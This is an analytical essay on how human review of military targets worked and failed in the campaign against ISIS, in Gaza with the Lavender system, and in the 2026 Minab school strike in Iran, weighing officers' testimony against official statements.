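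Some targets expire before anyone looks at them. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) models tasks that lose value the longer they wait for a human operator, and *Stochastic and deterministic models of targeting, with Dynamic and Error-Prone BDA*, a study of targeting queues, lists losses from target-list tracking among the things its simpler version omits. Expiry keeps the backlog from growing without limit. If every target in the example lapsed after two days, the backlog at 1,200 nominations a day would level off at about 2,000. But reviewers who took the oldest cases first would then spend all their time on targets that were about to lapse. Taking the newest first would give them fresher intelligence, though 200 targets a day would lapse without a review.

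The example also assumes that the catch rate depends only on time. Reviewers get tired, and they sometimes reject correct targets. They may also rely on the same data that misled the tool, so even the full half hour might not reveal the mistake.

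## Backlogs and looser approval in the air campaign against ISIS

The Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS), an armed group that grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, seized Mosul and much of northern Iraq in the summer of 2014. The United States began bombing it that August and led a coalition air campaign against it until March 2019. Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces did most of the ground fighting, and coalition aircraft struck targets on their behalf. Project Maven began only in 2017, so people both found and checked the targets for most of the campaign.

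*The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021) reconstructs how the coalition approved its strikes. The study, from the American research organisation RAND, draws on official records and interviews with more than 50 participants. The US Air Force sponsored it, and it covers airmen's complaints in more detail than the views of Iraqi and Syrian partners, which RAND learned mostly through anecdotes.

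### Who had to approve a strike

General Lloyd Austin, the head of US Central Command, approved the first strikes himself in early August 2014. After that, only Lieutenant General James Terry could approve them. In the autumn, the one-star generals who ran strike cells gained the authority too. A strike cell was a command post behind the front line, where staff watched drone video, took requests from partner troops through interpreters, and directed aircraft. In Iraq, an Iraqi or Kurdish official also had to agree to each strike.

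Central Command also set a "noncombatant casualty cutoff value" of zero. This value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must ask someone more senior to approve a strike. A strike that might kill even one civilian therefore needed approval from above the usual approver, and senior leaders had to review a large number of strikes. Many officers blamed the White House for the zero value, which senior Obama administration officials disputed.

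Pilots reported that approval for a target found in flight routinely took more than 30 minutes and sometimes took hours. These delays more likely came from relying on one busy general and limited surveillance than from the number of requests. Terry had to give immediate answers while also running the US Army's forces in the region. Approvers relied on drone video, but surveillance aircraft flew only 332 sorties in August 2014, compared with 2,164 in December. US aircraft carried out 105 strikes in the last three weeks of August, or about five a day, which would not fill a general's time even if he turned down several requests for each one he approved.

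Approval was much faster in Kobani, a Syrian town on the Turkish border that ISIS attacked that autumn. The air commander, Lieutenant General John Hesterman, said it took minutes on average. Tens of thousands of residents had fled, a clear front line separated the two sides, and three or four drones filmed the town continuously. Strikes in Syria also needed no approval from a host government. Staff still had to clear every attack in Kobani through a strike cell, but they could usually tell who they were looking at.

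### The complaints about slowness

In the first ten months of the campaign, 74% of the aircraft sent to attack ground targets came back without dropping a weapon. Senator John McCain called the air campaign "totally ineffectual". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, complained of "an excessive focus on the avoidance of collateral damage and casualties" and wanted a campaign against ISIS's leadership and resources in Syria. An A-10 pilot said he could not get authority to attack important ISIS sites in Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital. RAND's interviewees said Iraqi ground forces wanted the strikes they requested to come faster.

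These critics could point to the harm done by waiting. At its height, ISIS brutally ruled nearly 11 million people, and its fighters were easiest to hit in the first weeks of the campaign, when they still moved in convoys. By November 2014 they had largely stopped gathering in the open.

Hesterman answered that fighters had "wrapped" themselves around a friendly population and that telling the two apart in Iraq was nearly impossible because they dressed alike and used the same equipment. The coalition also depended on the Iraqi government, which could have withdrawn its invitation after a badly judged strike. Tarini and colleagues conclude that a more aggressive air war might have defeated ISIS sooner, but probably not by much, since few partner forces in 2014 could take and hold ground. That weakens the case for faster approval in the first year, but less so in the later battles, when partner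 troops were attacking and needed help within minutes.

### A shortage of finished targets

The coalition also struggled to produce deliberate targets, the ones a force plans in advance. It began with no list of validated targets in ISIS territory, and for the first year its staff could produce only a handful at a time. Each one usually took three to six weeks. Under what one officer called a "platinum standard", Central Command required a set number of hours of uninterrupted drone video of every site to make sure no civilians were there. If the video broke off, the count restarted from zero.

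The backlog therefore formed mostly before nomination, as intelligence that nobody had examined. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because "we didn't have the number of analysts". He did not say how many he had or needed. Elsewhere in the system, the two main strike cells in Iraq had about 50 people each, while the special operations cells for Syria ran day and night with about 20. The shortage of people came partly from choices about where to send them. The Air Force at first left many of its posts at the task force's headquarters empty because it did not treat them as a priority. It filled 109 of them in the autumn of 2017, three years into the campaign, to strengthen its role in surveillance, targeting and the direction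 of strikes.

According to Tarini and colleagues, more analysts would not have been enough. After more than a decade of supporting troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, staff were out of practice at planning deliberate strikes. Their software was old, and commanders had not told them which kinds of target mattered most. Drones were also scarce, and ground commanders kept most of them. At one point, six or seven reportedly circled over Ramadi, a fairly small Iraqi city, for days while the forces below were not moving. The air command eventually hired its own drones from contractors to watch potential targets elsewhere.

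When Lieutenant General Charles Brown took over the air command in June 2015, well over 90% of strikes were against dynamic targets, which crews or partner troops had found at short notice. He called the target development process "broken" and ordered his staff to fix it. They brought in analysts from intelligence organisations across the Defense Department and used documents from a May raid that had killed an ISIS finance official. In October 2015 aircraft struck 26 targets at the al-Omar oil field in Syria, the start of the campaign's first large deliberate operation.

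Brown had increased review capacity without dropping the video requirement. Over the second ten months of the campaign, the share of aircraft returning without dropping a weapon fell from 74% to 43%. RAND attributes the change partly to better intelligence and partly to looser rules. Iraqi forces had also begun attacking, which forced ISIS fighters into the open. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

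### Looser rules for money and oil

Until November 2015 the coalition did not attack the trucks that carried ISIS's oil, because it classed the drivers as civilians. On 16 November two aircraft dropped leaflets warning drivers to leave, and other aircraft then destroyed 116 trucks. Six days later another attack destroyed 283.

The coalition loosened its limit on civilian casualties soon afterwards. On 11 January 2016 it bombed a building in Mosul where ISIS stored cash. A US military spokesman indicated that planners had been willing to accept a single-digit number of civilian deaths to destroy tens of millions of dollars at such sites. Tarini and colleagues describe this as a slight relaxation of the rules and say that the general goal remained zero civilian deaths.

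Neither change relaxed the checks on intelligence. Staff had combined several sources to work out where in the building the money and the fighters were, and they chose weapons that would burn the cash with as little harm to civilians as possible. Commanders decided that the target was worth a higher risk to civilians. Any civilian deaths they expected from such a strike would have resulted from that policy, however much time reviewers had. A higher threshold does reduce the load on senior officers, though, because fewer cases reach them.

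### Approval moves down to advisers

The battle for Mosul began in October 2016, with several thousand ISIS fighters in and around a large, crowded city. They sent ten to fifteen car bombs a day, and about 80% of these killed or damaged Iraqi units. In narrow streets a car bomb could appear very close to the troops it was attacking, so a request for help was often useless if it waited half an hour.

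By December the attack on the eastern half of the city was stalling and the Iraqi counterterrorism troops were taking heavy losses. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who now commanded the coalition's task force, issued Tactical Directive 1. It let the commander of an American advisory team approve strikes if the team could guide aircraft or artillery onto the target itself. Previously, a one-star general had to approve them. Major General Joseph Martin, who commanded the coalition's land forces, called the resulting responsiveness "tremendous". One air controller told RAND that partner forces could not have taken Raqqa or the nearby town of Tabqah without the change.

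Most air strikes still went through the strike cells, which could usually approve them faster than advisers in the field. Advisers used the new authority mainly to return artillery fire. The directive may therefore have changed the review of bombing less than its wording suggests, though some decisions no longer required a general.

The approval process was even shorter for defensive strikes. When troops were under attack, a lieutenant colonel could approve a strike, because people may die while a general reads the request. But partner forces on the offensive come under fire for much of the day, so a rule written for emergencies can cover a large share of the strikes in such a campaign. The size of that share depends on what officers count as defence. A strike on a gunman who is shooting at a patrol clearly counts, while a strike on a house from which someone might shoot tomorrow can wait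 for a fuller review.

### What strike cells checked

Staff in the strike cells carried out a compressed review. They checked that a reported target was the enemy, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack and that no civilians were nearby, and then chose a weapon. They could also compare partner troops' reports, which were sometimes late or imprecise, with drone video if a drone was in the area.

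Two convoys that left Fallujah in June 2016 show how much preparation mattered. The first left in the morning and surprised the coalition. The vehicles scattered before the Baghdad strike cell could confirm that they belonged to ISIS, and the cell spent the rest of the day finding them again. The staff were ready when the second convoy set out that evening. They waited until it reached a narrow stretch of ground, had aircraft hit the two lead vehicles, let the passengers get out, and then had aircraft destroy the remaining vehicles, more than 150 of them. Fighters had been travelling with their families, so giving people time to get out probably saved civilians.

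Mistakes happened despite these checks. In May 2016 a coalition strike in northern Syria reportedly killed four to ten members of a Sunni Arab brigade that the United States had trained and equipped. The air command then revised how it developed targets and shared information with its partners.

### When the review outlasted the target

In Mosul the deliberate targeting process took four to six weeks, which was too slow to be useful. ISIS had learned to move important facilities every two weeks in areas under attack, so a target had often moved by the time staff approved it.

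Martin's staff set up a faster process that produced planned strikes in 24 to 48 hours. They used the land command's own surveillance aircraft and focused on the network that built and launched the car bombs. To gain time for this work, Martin had aircraft crater the roads the cars would use, with bombs that exploded ten feet underground and did little or no damage to nearby houses. Cratering an empty road needs much less review than bombing a workshop, since nobody has to establish who is inside.

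The new process was quicker partly because it had a narrow purpose and its own surveillance, so its speed doesn't prove that reviewers could have handled every kind of target in two days. The faster process did not necessarily produce worse targets, because a two-day-old record of a workshop may be more reliable than a five-week-old one with a fuller folder.

### Civilian deaths in Mosul and Raqqa

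The coalition released about 3,200 weapons a month between April 2016 and July 2017, the busiest period of the war, up from about 2,100 a month in the first 20 months. It averaged roughly 25 strikes a day in the busiest period, including artillery strikes. A strike could hit several targets, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 340 targets a day in the Iran war, but the reviewers who struggled in Iraq and Syria had far fewer targets to review each day.

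Partner forces attacked Raqqa from June to October 2017. Amnesty International and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths, collected about 1,000 victims' names, verified 641 deaths on the ground and estimated the total at 1,600, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) reports that coalition actions likely killed at least 1,600 civilians. Airwars worked on both counts, so they are not independent. RAND's later study reports up to 1,600 civilian casualties and the destruction of 60% to 80% of the city, according to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*.

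Many of those killed had been hiding. One strike brought down a five-storey building with families in the basement, killing at least 32 people, 20 of them children. A week later, another strike killed 27 civilians in a nearby building, many of them relatives of the first victims. Amnesty International describes a similar strike on 28 June 2017 that killed eight people in a building that a family of traders had stayed to protect.

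### Review, city fighting and policy

Lloyd Austin, by then Secretary of Defense, had asked for RAND's study of Raqqa. It drew on strike logs and interviews with more than 80 people, according to *Civilian Casualties*. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that the study found the main causes of civilian harm were conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence. The study does not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war. According to the study, US forces followed policies stricter than the law requires.

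Amnesty International disagrees, and finds prima facie evidence that several coalition attacks broke the law because the forces did not take adequate account of the civilians in the city. ISIS was using residents as human shields, but it had done so before, and Amnesty argues that the coalition knew this well before the battle. The disagreement is largely about whether planners who expect poor intelligence should treat it as a condition of city fighting and do their best, or hold back strikes on buildings until they know more.

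Some of the civilian harm in Raqqa came from decisions that target reviewers did not make and could not have changed, even with unlimited time. The coalition surrounded the city, which left civilians with fewer ways out, and relied on aircraft to keep its own ground force small. RAND found that the encirclement probably increased civilian harm and that the reliance on air power shifted risk from soldiers to residents, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties*.

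Modelling in Airwars' *UK Inquiry into Mosul and Raqqa 2018* (2018) showed that allegations of civilian casualties in Mosul closely followed the number of munitions fired. If each munition harmed about as many civilians throughout the battle, a sudden collapse in the quality of review is unlikely to be the main reason the toll rose. But allegations are not confirmed deaths, and changes in review, population and tactics could have offset one another. Looser approval can also raise the toll by letting more strikes go ahead, without making any single strike more dangerous.

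The slow approvals early in the campaign probably saved some people. Tarini and colleagues report that staff called off many strikes because the risk to civilians rose while they waited for a senior leader to decide. The wait gave staff time to notice civilians coming into view, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. When approval moved to lower ranks and became faster, staff had less time to notice them.

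Raqqa, where families sheltered in basements, is the clearest case in which more review might have helped. Drone video cannot show a family already underground, but several hours of it might show someone coming out for water. For most strikes near the front line, staff did not have that long because partner troops were under fire or drones were needed elsewhere. After Raqqa, RAND recommended preparing targeting teams better for fighting in cities, according to CNN (2022). Training could have taught reviewers to assume that there were people beneath a quiet apartment block.

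Adding analysts to the deliberate process would probably have prevented few of these deaths, because most strikes in the city battles were dynamic. Software that speeds up that process has the same limit. Votel supports using AI in target selection because it can go through data much faster than people. Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, has published a volume on the campaign with a chapter on using AI to speed up deliberate targeting. Such tools could have searched the intelligence that Votel's staff left unread, but they would not have provided the hours of unbroken video that the rules required for each site. If every site needed ten hours, for example, a drone that stayed overhead all day could cover two sites. A program that nominated 100 sites a day would need 50 drones, and the coalition had trouble sparing a few.

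## Reported reviews of about twenty seconds in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and a ground invasion. According to Abraham, the Israeli military had in earlier wars bombed people in their family homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check evidence that the target was a senior commander, then find his address and phone number and find out when he was home. The military called this process "incrimination". Staff could manage it because the list had only a few dozen names.

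After the attack, the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, regardless of rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands. That decision would have overwhelmed the old process even if people had found all the names. Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war, so staff turned to Lavender, the program that scores people by how closely they resemble known fighters.

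Abraham's investigation, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call published in April 2024, draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who served in the war. It does not name them, though it identifies some by initials. The Israeli military rejects their main claims.

### The check the officers described

Officers say staff at first checked whether Lavender had confused one person with another. About two weeks into the war, after a sample had put the program's accuracy at 90%, the military let them adopt its lists wholesale. They were then to treat its selection of a man much like an order. They did not have to find out why the program had picked him or examine the raw intelligence (calls, messages and images) behind his score.

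The only remaining identity check before the military bombed the home of a suspected junior fighter was to confirm that the target was male. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, did dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He listened for a man's voice. If he heard one, he had permission to bomb, subject to an examination of collateral damage.

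Sixty names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so B. could have spent several minutes on every name unless other duties filled his day. He said that the short check saved a lot of time, but also that it became the protocol because staff had found that Lavender was usually right. On his account, staff were following a lowered standard, so extra reviewers would have made little difference, since they too would only have listened for a man's voice.

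A longer review may have been feasible. At half an hour per name, the 50 reviewers in the earlier invented example would need 37 days to get through Lavender's 37,000 names, compared with about four hours at 20 seconds per name. Half an hour is probably much less than the old process took, but it is long enough to read some of the intelligence. The military would have had to bomb more slowly or start with the men it knew most about.

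### What a voice can reveal

The check relied on the belief that Hamas's armed wing and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, have no women in their ranks, so if a woman was using the phone that Lavender had linked to a fighter, the program had probably made a mistake. But most of the errors the officers describe involve men.

| Error | What the reviewer probably hears | Does the check catch it? |
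|---|---|---|
| A fighter has given his phone to his wife | A woman | Yes |
| A fighter has given his phone to his son, his brother or a stranger | A man | No |
| A man has the same name and nickname as a fighter | A man | No |
| A policeman, rescue worker or fighter's relative has contacts like a fighter's | Usually a man | Rarely |
| A former member has left Hamas | A man | No |
| The target is a boy | Depends on his age | Sometimes |

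B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a phone had been passed to another man, and that this was frequent. If he is right, the check completely missed the most common kind of error.

The check could catch a wrong name only if the reviewer heard a woman. Suppose 100 names in 1,000 are wrong and a woman is using the phone for 20 of them. A perfectly attentive reviewer would reject those 20 and pass the other 80. Listening for 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds would help only if the reviewer also paid attention to what the man was talking about. The real share of wrong names with a woman on the phone is unknown, but it was probably small, because a program that learns from the records of male fighters will mostly pick out men.

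B. also defended the program, saying that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. That is a reasonable argument for letting software propose names, but a much weaker one against examining the intelligence afterwards, because a reviewer who can only reject names cannot add anyone to the list out of anger.

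### Pressure, low rank and fixed limits

B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". On days when too few people scored high enough, staff lowered the cut-off. At times they also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and Lavender then flagged policemen and civil defence workers. More of the names are wrong when the cut-off is looser, so the review needs to be stricter, but the voice check would have passed nearly all of these men.

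The pressure also affected the next stage, tracking. A program called Where's Daddy? tracked marked men and alerted an officer when one entered his family home. Another officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank.

Many of the men on the list had so little military importance that one officer called them "garbage targets". Another, who defended the use of Lavender, said that analysts should spend time verifying senior commanders but not junior fighters. He argued that in war there is no time to build a case against everyone, so the military has to accept the program's margin of error and the civilian deaths that follow. But a mistaken strike on a supposed junior fighter can kill as many people as one on a supposed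 commander. It may kill more, because three officers said that the military saved its expensive bombs by using only unguided ones against junior targets, and the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house.

Two officers said the military also set a limit in advance on how many civilians a strike on a junior fighter could kill. One put it at 15 and the other at 20. B. recalled that the limit started at 15, fell to five after a week and later rose again. He said the limit of five made attacks very difficult because staff could not bomb a house when the whole family was in.

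In the campaign against ISIS, strikes above the casualty cutoff value were referred to a more senior officer. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said in 2021 that he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. In Gaza, according to an officer called A., staff could go up to 20 expected civilian deaths without special permission, so officers did not have to weigh each case.

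Staff compared the limit with an automated estimate of how many people were in the house. Officers told Abraham that software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. Such an estimate can be right for a neighbourhood but wrong for most of its houses, since some families leave together while others take in relatives. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside. In earlier wars, staff had watched homes to count the people in them, but they no longer did so. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined material that the military had published online, apparently by accident, and also concluded that the military's digital tools in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

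Suppose Lavender marks a policeman. The reviewer hears a man's voice and approves the target. Because the man's rank is low, no analyst reads his file, and the software estimates that the number of people in his house is below the limit. Nobody has checked whether he is a fighter. An officer weighing this strike individually would have two reasons to hesitate, the thin evidence and the man's low rank, but the fixed limit takes neither into account.

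Even a correctly identified target might have left before the strike. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved out with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. Checking the target's location again shortly before the strike might have saved those families. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home when the target was not there.

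### "Not feasible at all"

Some accounts of the reported 20-second reviews, including one in The Conversation, also quote an Israeli intelligence official as saying it was "not feasible at all" for a human to review every machine-generated target in Gaza. The quotation comes from Middle East Eye's 2023 article *Israel-Palestine war*, which attributes it to an unnamed Israeli expert in the military use of AI. He was talking about Gospel, the system that lists buildings, several months before the report on Lavender appeared. His remark is an expert's opinion about capacity, and the article does not present him as having reviewed targets.

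His opinion is also questionable. At Gospel's best-known rate of 100 targets a day, five people working ten hours a day could spend half an hour on each target. Review becomes infeasible only if the system nominates far more targets, if each one needs many hours, or if commanders will not wait.

The expert's stronger point was that the algorithm does not explain how it reaches its conclusions, which makes its results hard to check. A reviewer who receives a name and a score without reasons has to build the case from scratch, which takes about as long as it did before the software existed.

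### The Israeli military's reply

In a written reply to the Guardian, which had reported on the same six officers' accounts, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed fighters whom the military may attack. It says analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own, stricter directives.

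On civilian harm, the military says in its reply that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected collateral damage for every target, so officers may not approve strikes by category. It says commanders judge proportionality on what they know before a strike, and that it does not attack when it expects excessive harm. It regards unguided bombs as standard weapons that trained pilots can deliver precisely, and says most of the munitions it uses are guided. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and accuses Hamas of using civilians as shields.

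*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), published that June and last updated in October 2026, gives a longer account. In the process it describes, a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after hearing from other specialists. It says nobody may identify a person as a target solely because he appears in Lavender. The military argues that the tools reduce errors by giving the analyst relevant, up-to-date information, and calls the claim that they select targets autonomously "completely false".

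Most of this describes what the rules require, while the officers were describing what people did. The statements about procedure could all be true without showing how long an analyst spent on a junior fighter in October 2023. The rule against relying "solely" on the database is also fairly weak. Someone could argue that a voice check satisfies it because the voice is additional evidence, but 20 seconds of listening could hardly count as an independent examination of whether a man belongs to an armed group.

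Other evidence counts against the military's denial that any program predicts who is a terrorist. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", the head of the data science and AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit. Yoav described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, so the military could in principle be describing a different system. According to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, the military acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

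### Whether both accounts can be true

B. may have seen only an early stage, with other people doing the real vetting later, which would fit several descriptions of the Israeli process. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whose views Opinio Juris reports, call the tools "a very preliminary" step before a case reaches a "target room" with lawyers and senior intelligence officers. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* reports that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. According to the NZ Herald, an analyst vets Gospel's recommendations and a senior officer then adds those that pass to a target bank. Sylvia (2025) describes both programs as helping to build target profiles, which staff analyse before any strike.

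A lawyer's approval would not have made up for the missing check, because it relies on the facts in the file. Someone would have had to go back to the intelligence to discover that the man using the phone was the fighter's brother. A. and B. both told Abraham that they had served in target operation rooms, which is roughly where Mimran and Dahan say the careful work is done. Other people in those rooms may have done more than they did. But B. described a process in which a marked man became a target as soon as he came home, which leaves an analyst little time to study his file.

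The vetting could also have happened earlier. The military says that analysts had already assessed and categorised the intelligence that goes into Lavender, and that staff verify its data. This may amount to a proper review for known commanders, but that is less plausible for junior fighters if B. is right that Israel had not tracked them before the war. Staff could also confirm that an intercepted call is genuine without establishing that the caller is a fighter.

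Another explanation is that staff did not follow the rule for junior targets for a few weeks. The military could then be right about its standing procedure and the officers right about what happened in those weeks. This seems the most likely explanation, but it does not resolve the whole conflict. The officers say that the military authorised them to skip the examination and that it set the civilian limits itself. The military insists that its legal policy did not change during the war and that its procedures forbid approving strikes by category. If officers did receive such permission, the military's reply is misleading even where it quotes the rules accurately.

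The officers also disagree about dates. The military reportedly began using Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war. But an officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior fighters stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. In a third account, everyone whom Lavender had marked entered the tracking system a few weeks into the war, when ground troops went into Gaza. If E. is right about the whole military, the bombing had nearly ended by the time the voice check became the only check. He may have known only his own unit's work, or the officers may have misremembered. B. spoke of killing "thousands of people", but the testimony does not establish how many of them went through a 20-second review.

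### Six anonymous sources

Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000 and two gave the civilian limits, while Abraham attributes the rule about checking only the target's sex to his sources in general. The Guardian's report relied on the same six people, so it is not separate confirmation. The six were not a random sample of intelligence staff, since colleagues who worked more carefully or had no regrets had less reason to talk to a journalist. B. agreed to speak partly because he thinks the bombing will endanger Israelis in the long run, and another officer came forward because of a strike that had troubled him.

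Their accounts are still fairly strong evidence that such reviews took place. The officers admitted their own part in killing civilians, which people rarely invent. One of them defended relying on Lavender, and all six supported to some degree the military's accusation that Hamas operates among civilians. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, which fits the officers' description of strikes on homes. But the toll would look much the same whether reviewers spent 20 seconds or two hours on each name, provided the military was willing to bomb the houses.

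Outside specialists remain cautious about the details. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems, though its author thinks the evidence points to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy. He had earlier attributed a more limited role to such programs, and writes that the reports on Lavender challenged many of his assumptions. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, calls the reporting highly limited and hard to verify, but treats it as serious enough for a legal analysis. She concludes that commanders need sufficient time to verify an algorithm's recommendations.

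The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) cites a former British army officer, whom it describes as well connected in the Israeli military. He says target officers are content to approve a strike at a probability of about 80%, and may accept 60% for a valuable target but want 95% for a minor one. His account is second-hand and hard to reconcile with the 2024 testimony that minor targets got the least scrutiny and that staff lowered the cut-off when names ran short. The practice may have changed in the meantime, since Abraham's sources said the military had stopped mass-producing junior targets by the spring of 2024.

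The military has records that could test both accounts. If analysts examined each of Lavender's suggestions in the autumn of 2023, they should have rejected many of them, perhaps one in ten if the program was as accurate as staff believed. Neither of the military's statements gives how many suggestions analysts rejected or how long they spent on each name.

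## Overridden re-vetting warnings in the 2026 war with Iran

The officers who described the Gaza reviews said their rules no longer required anyone to examine the intelligence on a junior fighter. Officials told CNN that in the war with Iran, American targeting systems did display warnings that old target records needed re-vetting. Senior commanders approved some of the flagged targets anyway, and one of the strikes hit a primary school.

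On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The provincial governor put the time at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing began, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. US forces were attacking a neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported that the US military's preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

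Published death tolls run from just over 150 to 182. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, while Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. In early April the general prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

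The prosecutor's figure is probably the best of the Iranian ones because it came later and includes details of who the dead were, but it comes from the Iranian state. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the journalist Banafsheh Zand said that nobody outside the regime had confirmed the toll, and asked why boys would have been in a girls' school. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, so the many reports calling it a "girls' school" were probably wrong. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of victims with details on body bags and caskets, which supports those individual deaths but cannot confirm the total.

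### A school on the site of a base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school as part of the military compound. By 2016, a fence divides the two and the school has its own entrance, Straight Arrow News reports. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An image from December 2025 shows people playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on CNN's findings. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings. This part of the story is well established because anyone can check the commercial images.

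The rest of the account depends much more on unnamed officials, who say that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this tool had no link to the official target database, which continued to list the building as a military facility. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database.

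That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Only certain accounts can change the controlled records, so a remark typed into a separate tool doesn't correct a record unless someone with such an account enters the change in the database.

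Accounts differ slightly on how old the intelligence was. CNN's sources described data more than ten years old, whereas the New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. Imagery from 2019 should have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the football pitch. It may have been too coarse to show them, or "seven years" may be approximate. Staff may also have mistaken a clearly visible school for part of a base because it was recorded that way. In that case, newer images would have helped only if someone had compared them with older ones to see what had changed.

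### A warning that a signature could clear

CNN published its account of the warnings on 7 July. According to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike. One said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

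The sources told CNN that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted in Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. A Bulgarian summary of CNN's report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve a flagged target before it could go on the strike list.

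If these accounts are right, the warning worked, since it appeared before the strike and correctly called for re-vetting. The weakness was that a senior officer could approve the target instead of having it re-vetted. That officer was probably also under pressure to produce targets. Three of CNN's sources said that Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began.

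Overriding such warnings can take far less time than re-vetting the targets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strike list has 1,000 targets and 600 of them carry a warning about old intelligence. If re-vetting takes two hours per target, the 600 targets require 1,200 hours of analysts' time, or more than two days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. An officer who overrides the warnings and spends ten seconds approving each flagged target can clear all 600 in 100 minutes.

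The override will also usually look justified afterwards. Most military bases remain military bases, so perhaps only 12 of the 600 sites have changed use. An officer who approves every flagged target without re-vetting will be right 98% of the time, and may come to treat the warning as a formality. Re-vetting delays the officer and the war plan, but the people harmed by skipping it are those in the 12 buildings that have changed use.

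A warning that a target's record is old is also weak evidence on its own when much of the target list is old, as CNN's sources say it was. The warning would have been far harder to dismiss alongside the 2019 note, which described what had changed at this site. According to one of CNN's sources, that finding never reached the main database or the decision-makers. On this account, commanders had reason to know the target was unverified when they approved it, but nobody had told them it was a school. Approving it was still a serious failure, because re-vetting exists to find what a record has missed.

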